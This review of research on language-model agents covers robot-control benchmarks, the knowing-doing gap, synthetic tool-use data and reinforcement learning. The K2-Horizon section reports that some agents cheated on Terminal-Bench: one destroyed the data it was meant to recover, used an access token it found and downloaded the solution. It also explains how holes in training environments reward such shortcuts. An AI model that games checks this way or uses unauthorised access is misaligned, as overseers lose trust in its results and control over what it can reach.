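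Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google trained further for reasoning about robots, averaged only 27%. This suggests that such training does little for this kind of judgement. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Google did not specify which Gemini model it had started from, and the robotics version responded about as fast as a model smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores don't show how well models from late 2026 would do.

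### From commands to motors

*Butter-Bench* kept the level of control fixed. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, varied it. Working with Anthropic, they tested twelve models on several simulated machines, including a four-legged robot, a humanoid and an arm, and gave the models up to four ways to control them:

- In direct control, the model sets forces or small movements itself, one step at a time.
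- In programmatic control, the model writes a Python program that reads the sensors and drives the motors.
- In the third method, the model sets up reinforcement learning and trains a separate small network to do the job.
- In policy control, the model gives instructions to a network that somebody has already trained to walk or to move an arm.

The models did badly at controlling legs directly. No model got the humanoid, which has 29 joints, to stand up from the ground by any method. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot, which has 12 joints, balanced by direct control but could not get it to stand up.

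Models did better when they wrote programs to control the robot. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 were far behind the best Claude models at driving the four-legged robot's motors directly, but they wrote programs that balanced it about as well. The body and the task were the same, so this difference must come from whether the model drove the motors itself or wrote a program to do it. A balancing program uses a general rule, such as pushing back harder the further the body tilts, and the computer applies it many times a second. Engineering textbooks and published code contain many such rules, but few lists of the exact forces a particular robot needs to recover from a particular stumble.

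The balancing trials lasted only about two seconds, and the programs usually failed on the first of several allowed attempts. When the four-legged robot started on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand up. In the simplest tasks, training a network by reinforcement learning usually worked less well than writing a program, probably because the model also had to design the reward and the training schedule.

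To control a robot arm, the models received camera images and gripper readings and sent back hand movements. Each model attempted 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, five times each. The most successful model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its attempts, and several completed none. Newer models nearly always made some progress, such as reaching the right object, but partial progress can be a poor guide to completion. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

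With high-level commands, the models could set the four-legged robot's speed and direction while a trained network moved its legs. Berman and colleagues gave them eleven tasks, including searching a room, getting through a maze and returning to the start from memory. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines full and partial successes, Mythos Preview scored 54 at its best setting and Opus 4.6 about 40. The models could walk to a visible target, but they failed when they had to keep track of their position for long.

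A few trials with a real four-legged robot had similar results. No model completed a lap of an office corridor using vision alone. The models missed turns or acted as if they had already made them. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until somebody stopped it.

### Adding recorded movements

A robot policy trained on recordings can supply the detail that text lacks. Berman and colleagues used one called MolmoAct, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, adjust or replace it. With this help, every language model completed far more of the 40 kitchen tasks than when it controlled the arm directly.

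But every language model also did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, reduced performance more by intervening than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did, because it too often replaced good movements with its own. On tasks that the policy had learned, a general model's judgement about where to move the hand mostly made the results worse.

The researchers then made up three new tasks using scenes from the same collection. MolmoAct could not complete any of them, even though the objects and the kitchen were familiar. Its training recordings covered gripping and placing in detail, but evidently not what these tasks required. Several of the language models had some success, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. The older Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, so they seem not to have detected that it was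 now failing.

There were few trials (36 for each model on the new tasks), but the experiment separates the two limits on learning from examples fairly well. The recordings supplied detail but covered few tasks. The language model's training text described far more tasks than the model could carry out with its own movements. Combining the two helped only when the language model could identify which one to rely on.

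### Rival explanations

Differences in recorded detail might not be the main reason for these results. Controlling a robot also requires a model to interpret images, and playing ARC-AGI-3 requires it to recognise shapes and movements among 4,096 cells, even though it receives each grid as text, while editing code requires neither. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much the grids add to the games' difficulty by replacing them with short strings of text in five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games, cleared every level of all five. The text versions could not reproduce every puzzle exactly, because some of the original logic is spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The result still suggests that much of the original difficulty came from reading the grid and reasoning about space.

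ARC Prize disagrees that perception was holding the models back. It cites Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% with the Duke harness, where the model received the game in the usual format. But that harness let the model write code to extract information from earlier frames, so it may not have had to read them unaided. Both findings can be correct if the models can obtain the information but often fail to turn it into a useful description by themselves.

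In robotics, Berman and colleagues tried several visual aids. Depth maps and labelled outlines of objects made little difference. A cursor that the model could place on an image to identify what was there and its distance raised Mythos Preview's success with the arm from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks. For the walking robot, a compass reading helped every model tested. The useful aids gave the model a specific fact about position or direction, in words or numbers. So poor spatial perception explains a good part of the failures, but even with the cursor, Mythos Preview still failed at the arm tasks about two thirds of the time.

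The models are too slow to control a real legged robot, which needs about 83 commands a second. Even without reasoning, they could give only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Slowness can't explain the legged robot's results, though, because the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out each command. They did not pause it for the robot arm, which has a fixed base and doesn't fall over while it waits. Longer reasoning made little difference to most models and sometimes made them perform worse.

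The ease of getting feedback is a stronger candidate. On the simplest control tasks, older and newer Claude models did about equally poorly on their first attempts, but the newer ones improved much more when they could try again. One of these tasks, a kind of pinball called TwinFlipper, was new to all the models, but the newer ones still learned from their failures when they wrote programs for it. An agent working in software can try as many times as its budget allows, while a robot in somebody's kitchen may get only one attempt.

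Repeated attempts did not always help, though. In one navigation task, the models had to plan their whole route down an L-shaped hallway without seeing anything on the way. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, but on a longer course neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. When the researchers deleted most of the earlier record during arm tasks, only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse. The other models had apparently been relying on the last few steps. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, keeping old reasoning tripled a model's score.

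Checkable results, which the designers of ARC-AGI-3 would stress, can't explain the differences alone, because a simulator can check whether a plate is on the stove as exactly as a test can check a program. Such results help mainly because developers can use them in training, and training costs money. The designers expect companies to invest first in areas where they can assemble the data cheaply and earn a return, as they have with software.

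Code is complete, which makes it easy to learn from and also easy to run, check and train on, so the effect of developers' effort is hard to separate from the effect of detail in the text. The comparison between writing a balancing program and driving the motors keeps the task and the robot's body the same, but it doesn't control for the training that had already made these models good at programming.

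A single model can still perform much better in one domain than in another. GPT-6 Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, but it failed most of the trials in which Zhang and colleagues gave it direct control of two robot arms. GPT-5.5 had hardly ever succeeded in those trials, so direct robot control can also improve quickly. The scores don't show whether Astra's gain came from general ability or from training on similar control tasks.

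## Stating the right action and taking another

A model can have the information it needs to act correctly and still act wrongly. GPT-5.4's ordinary cooking plans contained hazards that it could identify when told to check each step. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, the difference between how often a model states the right action and how often it takes that action.

The size of the gap between what a model knows and what it does depends on what researchers count as knowing. Some look for correct values in the model's written reasoning, some ask it separate questions about the situation, and some train a classifier to read information from the network's internal activity. A model can pass any of these tests without stating the right action.

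### Choosing between slot machines

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave a text version of a slot-machine problem to Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt describes a room with 5, 10 or 20 buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know. At each of 50 steps, the model presses a button and reads the reward. The goal is to get the highest total reward.

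A player who always presses the button that has paid best so far may never discover a better one. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by adding a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely tried:

UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of this button. After ten presses, the values might be:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB |
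|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.40 | 1.24 | 1.64 |
| Green | 0 | None yet | Infinite | Infinite |

The rule chooses green because an untried button gets an infinite bonus. Without green, it would choose blue. Red has a higher average reward, but blue has been pressed only three times, which is weak evidence about its value.

Schmied and colleagues told the 27B model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the values and act on them, in 64 games. They counted its reasoning as correct if the highest calculated value belonged to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. By this standard, 87% of its reasoning was correct. In those cases, the paper reports that the model pressed the best button 21% of the time and 58% of the time made the greedy choice, which was the button with the highest UCB among those it had already tried.

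The paper is inconsistent about these figures. Its introduction gives the greedy share as 64% instead of 58%, and an appendix gives the share of correct reasoning as 89% instead of 87%. Different denominators may explain part of the inconsistency. The paper describes the 87% as the sum of one row of its results, which suggests that the 58% and 21% are shares of all decisions. If so, the model made the greedy choice in about 67% of the cases with correct reasoning (58/87) and the best choice in about 24%. On any of these readings, it made the greedy choice more than half the time when its own values favoured another button.

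The greedy choice can differ from the best choice only while some button is untried. Every greedy mistake therefore meant going back to a tried button when the rule required an untried one, so the gap in this experiment is mostly a failure to explore.

In a sample response, the model had pressed only blue and green. It correctly gave the other buttons infinite values and added, "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. The action matched the stated conclusion. The mistake came earlier, when the model drew the wrong conclusion from the values it had calculated, so it never stated the right action.

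A weaker model may fail to work out the right action in the first place. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons, in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and then acted correctly in 41.6% of those. For PaperGuide-7B, a model for reading scientific papers, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Both models failed mostly because they did not identify the best button.

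### Habits and missing examples

The Gemma models also explored too little when the prompt didn't mention UCB. Given ten buttons, the 9B and 27B models tried 6.5 on average and the 2B model tried four. All three rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses. When told to answer without reasoning, they tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

The smallest model also tended to copy the most frequent press in its history. Schmied and colleagues built histories of random presses and then repeated the last press up to 100 times. By the paper's headline figures, the 2B model pressed the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another button in the record had given a higher reward. The 27B model did so 14% of the time.

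Prediction could easily produce this copying habit, just as a model that learns to drive from recordings may repeat its last action. Auto-suggestive delusion could also produce it. But the 27B model had mostly lost the habit and still failed to explore, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

Another possible cause is a shortage of examples. Textbooks explain the UCB formula, but there are probably few written records of somebody following it press by press. Schmied and colleagues generated records of 32,000 games for each combination of button count and level of randomness, and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as UCB, whether or not the records included the calculations. Examples can therefore supply the missing behaviour, but their absence may not have caused the problem, because the same training would also have overridden a greedy habit.

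When the researchers made the 27B model try every button once at the start of each game, it came close to UCB's performance without further training. It could choose well between buttons once it had a result for each, which suggests that the fault lay in not trying them all.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning and button presses. They penalized each reply without a valid action by five points.

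After 30,000 updates, both models scored closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of buttons the 2B model tried fell at first but ended about 12 percentage points higher than before training. After short runs of repeated presses, it copied the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but copying remained common after long runs. Adding a point during training for each untried button pressed raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%, so rewarding results alone had produced much less exploration than training could achieve.

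Without written reasoning, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained 2B model that used it. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 tokens to 512 brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model.

The researchers also trained the 2B model to play tic-tac-toe, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program. The prompt included a list of legal moves. Without that list, the model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent.

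Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap only in the 27B model and applied reinforcement learning only to the two smaller models. More exploration should narrow the gap, since it consists mostly of failing to explore, but they do not report repeating the UCB test after training.

### Correct facts and wrong actions

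In many tasks, an agent has to combine several facts to find the right action. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested whether agents fail because they misread the facts or because of what happens afterwards. Most of their 17 fast systems were "System One" models, which score a list of possible actions in a single pass without writing any reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering.

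The test used 19,663 situations from household games, customer service, web navigation, coding and other tasks. For each one, the researchers asked for the next action. They separately asked factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was holding. For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions occurred where the system had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1 had the highest share:

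| GPT-6.1's factual answers | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 84.4% | 9.9% |
| At least one wrong | 4.0% | 1.7% |

The 85% figure is high largely because GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of situations, so most of its errors would occur there even if misreading had no effect. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of the situations it had read correctly and in 30% of the others, so misreading went with nearly three times the error rate. Li and colleagues also found that the share of errors after correct reading grows as systems become more accurate, partly because more accurate systems misread fewer situations.

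Some of the "wrong" actions were also as good as the expected ones. The researchers worked out the consequences of actions in the simulated games and found that 34% of the errors GPT-6.1 made after reading the situation correctly in ALFWorld were optimal moves, as were 64% and 96% in two other games. In customer service, 80% of its errors were replying to the customer or rechecking a record when the expected answer was another tool call, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed. These responses may be too cautious, but they hardly show a failure to act on knowledge.

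A system can also answer every question correctly and still lack a fact that nobody asked about. Li and colleagues ruled this out with 1,200 invented situations, each with an ordered list of four rules and a default action. The system had to apply the first rule whose condition was true. The factual questions covered all four conditions, so correct answers settled what to do. The table shows how often three of the systems chose correctly:

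| Information in the prompt | JEV (System One) | Qwen3.8-27B (no reasoning) | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of events | 79.1% | 79.7% | 92.8% |
| Record and the system's own factual answers | 96.8% | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| List of facts without the record | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |

JEV and Qwen3.8-27B could find the facts in the record and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but often failed when they had to do both at once. About half of JEV's errors came from skipping a rule that applied and using a later one whose condition was also true. Most of the rest came from acting on a true fact that was irrelevant to the rules. Adding the same amount of irrelevant information made both systems worse, so the improvement wasn't due to the extra text alone.

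This is good evidence that failing to combine facts can cause the gap. A model can avoid this failure without writing any reasoning, as Gemma-4-31B did when it scored 99.1% from the record. GPT-6.1 mostly had a different problem, since it had all four facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors.

When the rules are explicit, a developer can leave the final choice to ordinary code. A program that applied the rules to the systems' own factual answers chose correctly between 96% and 100% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends using an external interpreter to run an algorithm that a model can write correctly but can't carry out.

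Li and colleagues also found mixed evidence about habit. When told that a cooking game's rules differed from the usual ones, the strong systems followed the new rules in 90–99% of situations, so they could override a familiar pattern. When the researchers instead edited a customer's record so that company policy required a different action, four strong systems read the new entry correctly every time but changed their action in only 22–57% of cases.

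In ALFWorld's open-ended household tasks, the systems often lacked a plan. Giving JEV the relevant facts raised its accuracy by about 5 points, while giving it the next subgoal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance, raised it by 16. JEV named the right subgoal only 67% of the time. But in 37% of its errors, JEV had identified every fact and the subgoal correctly in separate requests, as had another system, Clef, in 48% of its errors. These cases come closest to stating the right action and taking another, although a subgoal is less specific than an action.

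### Reading knowledge from the network

A model's answers to separate questions may draw on information it didn't use when it acted. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate what a model's internal activity represents around the moment it decides. They studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model received the whole map before each move.

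They trained classifiers to estimate the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. They called the resulting probabilities its belief. They then inferred how much the model valued each possible next state from the moves it made. The belief-action gap of a move a is

R = max E[value after a′] − E[value after a],

where the maximum is over all possible moves a′, and E is the average under the estimated belief. If moving left is worth 0.9 on average, moving right is worth 0.3 and no other move is worth more than 0.9, a model that moves right has a gap of 0.6.

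The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move before reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. After reasoning, the classifiers were worse at identifying the model's position in situations they had not been trained on, with accuracy falling from 35% to 13%. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from a more accurate representation of the map.

The inferred values are the weakest part of this measurement. They predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, so some of the measured gap may be error in those estimates. In a related four-room grid, the same procedure predicted the best moves with 96% accuracy and the model's actual moves with 45%. The model's internal activity evidently contained enough information to work out a good move, but a classifier trained on the right answers may combine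 that information in a way the model doesn't.

The researchers found only three cases in which the model walked into a wall that it correctly reported when asked separately. They found much more evidence that its moves followed its written reasoning. When they inserted a sentence stating that its second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice every time its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice about 10% of the time. At the last point tested in the reasoning, the model always preferred the move it then made. As in the Gemma example, the errors arose during the reasoning, not between its conclusion and the action.

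A medical study reported a larger gap, but its two figures measure different things. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard, to Qwen 2.5 7B. A classifier using the model's internal activity scored 98.2% on AUROC, the probability that a random hazardous case scores higher than a random harmless one. The model's answers identified 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first, but the result isn't the share of hazards that were detectable in the model's internal activity but missing from its answers.

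The detection figure also depended on a keyword search that missed some good answers, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised it to 72.9%. The classifier's task may also have been easier than it seems, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only where a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%. A gap may well remain after these corrections, but it is probably much smaller than the 53 points that Basu and colleagues report.

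### Larger models

Larger models still have trouble turning a correct diagnosis into a good decision. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, affected costs. Each week, every model had to write down its assessment of the situation and place an order.

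All four models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Deb and Krishnan scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 matches a simple rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 matches a program that calculates the probability of each hidden condition from the same weekly reports. The scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two of the four models did worse than the simple rule, even though they identified problems slightly faster than the other two.

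In the scenarios with long-lasting problems, the models ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem. This is partly because the problems that are easiest to notice also cause the most shortages. The two lowest-scoring models had the fewest shortages in these weeks and seem to have spent too much on preventing them. For example, shipping a unit by air costs $15, compared with $4 by sea, and each unit of missed demand costs $20, so rushing every order can cost more than it saves.

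A model that makes a correct diagnosis may still not know which order to place. The reference program simulates about 200 possible futures before each decision and was given the exact probabilities of the hidden changes, whereas the models were given only a general description. Much of the shortfall could therefore come from difficulty calculating the best order. To test for a knowing-doing gap in the strict sense, an experimenter would have to ask the models which order was best and then check whether they placed it.

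## How training on consequences changes the predictor

Text rarely shows someone working through a long task with software tools, reading each result and recovering from mistakes. Developers who want a model to do this work now produce such records themselves, mostly by having other models write them. They train the model to imitate these records, and they also train it with reinforcement learning on its own attempts at tasks.

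### Producing the missing records

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes long-term planning and tool use as rare in natural data. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), open-source material also contains too little high-quality data to train capable programming agents at scale.

Moonshot first trained the Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reference material, some of which another model had reworded. In a test with an early version, ten passes over the original encyclopedia text gave 23.8% accuracy on a set of factual questions, while one pass over ten rewordings gave 28.9%. Berglund and colleagues had found that rewording also makes a model more likely to act on information in its training text.

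To teach tool use, the team then generated transcripts in four steps:

1. They collected descriptions of over 3,000 real software tools and generated more than 20,000 invented ones, for areas such as financial trading and robot control.
2. They combined the tools with different prompts to make thousands of agents, and wrote tasks for each agent with explicit criteria for success.
3. A language model played the user, and a simulator played the tools. The simulator kept track of the effects of every command and sometimes returned partial failures.
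4. Another language model judged each transcript, and the team kept only those that met the criteria.

This produced tens of thousands of examples. Unlike most writing, they give each command in the form a scaffold executes, and they can include errors and the agent's corrections. A simulated tool may not behave like the real one, so for programming tasks the team also ran code on real systems and used test results as feedback.

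Training only on successes may make a model overconfident. Douglas and colleagues showed that a model retrained only on profitable trades would stay wrongly certain of a profit. Similarly, a model trained only on successful transcripts may learn that an agent's guesses usually turn out well.

Other developers use similar methods. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that scored 60 on Tau2-Bench, a test of agents that deal with customers, after training on simulated tool use without dedicated reinforcement learning. Kimi K2, which was trained with both, scored 66.1, though the two models differ in many other ways. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes a way to generate tool-use transcripts from ordinary text without a prepared set of tools. Its reported gains suggest that ordinary text contains useful procedures, even if they aren't written as a series of commands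 and results.

Outsiders usually can't check how much each kind of data contributes. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the reports on five leading model families, including Kimi K2, all describe synthetic data as the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. None of the five developers released the data or explained in detail how they produced it.

### One model's training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of a different family of models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Its training went through four stages:

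| Stage | Amount | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15.1 trillion tokens | Web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing |
| Mid-training | 1.9 trillion tokens | Long documents, reasoning, code and agent transcripts |
| Reinforcement learning | About 5 days | Scores for its own attempts at tasks |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 330 billion tokens | Transcripts written mainly by two other models |

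The "ordinary text" in the first stage included roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text that the team had generated for pre-training, so a base model of this kind predicts a mixture of human and machine writing.

For reinforcement learning, the team trained five copies of the model, one each on web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, then merged their parameters into one model. The tool-use copy worked with real databases, and its score depended partly on the final contents of the database. For the search and office-work copies, the team varied the tool names and wordings from task to task so that the copies would not depend on one interface.

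The model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i receives the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. It applies these advantages only to the tokens that the model wrote. Tool results stay in the context, but the model is not trained to predict them, whereas pre-training trains it to predict every token.

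If all the attempts in a group receive the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the team discards the group. In practice, this limits what the model can learn from reward. The team used 32 attempts per task for search and office work. With that many attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time produces at least one success in 97% of groups, while a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts does so in only 3%. Partial credit helps, because failed attempts can then receive different scores. Moonshot avoided this by choosing problems that its model could already solve some of the time.

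### What each stage taught

The K2 Team compared the model's behaviour after each training stage on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a live computer terminal. Commands can hang, and the agent has to decide whether to wait or interrupt them. The test's scaffold also requires a reply format that did not appear in mid-training or reinforcement learning.

| | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning | Released model |
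|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Attempts with a long run of interrupt commands | 12.9% | 11.6% | Under 1% |
| Replies rejected for their format, per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by about eight points, although none of its tasks were related to this test. The model still got stuck interrupting a command about as often as before, but it stopped sending exactly the same commands over and over. Waits rose from under 5% of the commands it repeated to about half, and they made up nearly all of them in the released model.

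The training data explain much of the last change. The K2 Team examined turns in which the terminal's output had not changed since the previous turn. The agent waited in none of the 446 such turns in the terminal transcripts from the last part of mid-training, but it waited in 70.1% of them in the transcripts used for fine-tuning in this scaffold. The earlier data had almost no examples of waiting, a small but necessary action, and the fine-tuning demonstrations added them.

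This comparison doesn't show that demonstrations are generally better than reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning data included transcripts from the same scaffold that the test uses, and fine-tuning came last. But a smaller model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters, passed 62.6% of the time without any reinforcement learning, so much of what a model needs for this test can come from imitation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which wrote the demonstrations, had probably learned partly from reward, so their transcripts may have passed on some of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

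A passing score also measures only what the test checks. The K2 Team had another model review the 500 passing attempts, and it flagged 24 as cheating. In one, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, then found an access token on the machine and downloaded the task's solution from a public website. Counting the 24 as failures lowers the pass rate to 66.9%.

Training environments can have similar holes. During reinforcement learning, an access token in the team's systems initially let agents look up solutions in the team's private files. *K2-Horizon* does not establish that this caused the later cheating. But training on consequences rewards whatever produces a high score, so a model trained in an environment with a hole like this can learn to look for answers instead of working them out.

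### New abilities or more frequent successes

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model more likely to produce solutions it already found occasionally. A rise in the average score is consistent with either explanation.

Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

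1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose that a test contains two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better when it gets only one attempt, but it can no longer solve one of the problems. If training had instead taught it to solve problems that the original model nearly always failed, pass@256 would have gone up as well.

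Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that had learned from automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

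In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Similarly, the coverage profile of Chen, Huang and colleagues can get worse when a model improves on common cases and neglects rare ones.

With so many attempts, a model might guess the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. Programming problems showed the same pattern, and a random guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests for those.

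The researchers also calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction loss per token, so it is low when a model predicts the text well. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity for the base model. This suggests that training selected from what the base model already tended to write, although the comparison covered only two problems.

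By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can introduce new patterns of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they studied did not.

The models may have needed longer or more varied training. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a much larger scale would change this. They also suggest that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain new kinds of experience. Their single-answer tasks did not allow such interaction.

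*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a different procedure raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The procedure first uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new solutions more reliable. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the guidance brings in ideas from outside the model, so the result does not show that reward alone would have been enough, and it is compatible with the conclusion of Yue and colleagues.

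The distinction between new and more frequent solutions is also blurry, because a language model gives nearly every string some probability and would eventually produce any solution with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic limit. A model is then "unable to solve" a problem if a solution is too unlikely to appear within that many attempts.

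For agents, a large change in how often the model takes the right step can amount to a new ability, because the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. Pass@256 would then rise from almost zero to almost 100%, even though the base model could already do every step.

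The model could hardly learn this from the full task, because it would almost never succeed and be rewarded. It would have to practise the steps in shorter tasks or earn credit for partial progress. The K2-Horizon results don't show whether agents' abilities actually grow in this way, because the team reported ordinary pass rates instead of pass@k for large k. The change in waiting looks more like a rare behaviour becoming common, since the model already waited occasionally before reinforcement learning.

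### The cost to prediction

Training a model to act can make it a worse predictor of other people's text. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained on human preferences. The preference-trained versions had higher perplexity on every kind of text tested, including web pages, scientific papers and news. They were worse even at predicting conversations with chatbots, the kind of text their preference training was meant to improve. When the researchers further trained both versions on the kind of text being tested, the base models still predicted it better.

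The preference-trained models were much better than base models at predicting their own text. When continuing its own text, a preference-trained model assigned its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. For a base model, the average was well below 0.7 on both its own text and human-written text.

Li and colleagues also generated 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that the base and preference-trained models used a similar variety of phrases overall. Even so, the preference-trained model repeated long phrases across its replies. On average, its most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of them. The repeated phrases tended to come in the same order, with more varied text between them, as if the replies followed a common outline.

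Li and colleagues suggest that an agent needs this kind of predictability. To carry out a plan, it has to be fairly sure what it will do later, whereas a good predictor of human writing has to preserve all the uncertainty about what people might write next. This is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out the simpler explanation that people preferred replies with a familiar structure and training reproduced it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the loss may have changed. The researchers propose that developers who need both abilities could keep the base model for prediction and use the further-trained model to act.

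A loss of variety can also hurt an agent when a task requires it to explore, as the slot-machine games did.

### Recognising its own text

The greater confidence of post-trained models on their own writing is the subject of the 2026 study by Asvin G. and Lindsey. They measured it with entropy, the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0. One that gives "milk" and "eggs" a probability of 1/2 each has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33.

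When the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own replies, its median entropy was 0.02 nats, so it was nearly certain of most tokens. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74 nats, about the same as for a choice among six equally likely tokens. Part of this gap comes from the difference between chatbot replies and web pages. The study's comparison of five models avoids this problem because all of them answered the same 20 questions. In that comparison, each model was most certain about its own text.

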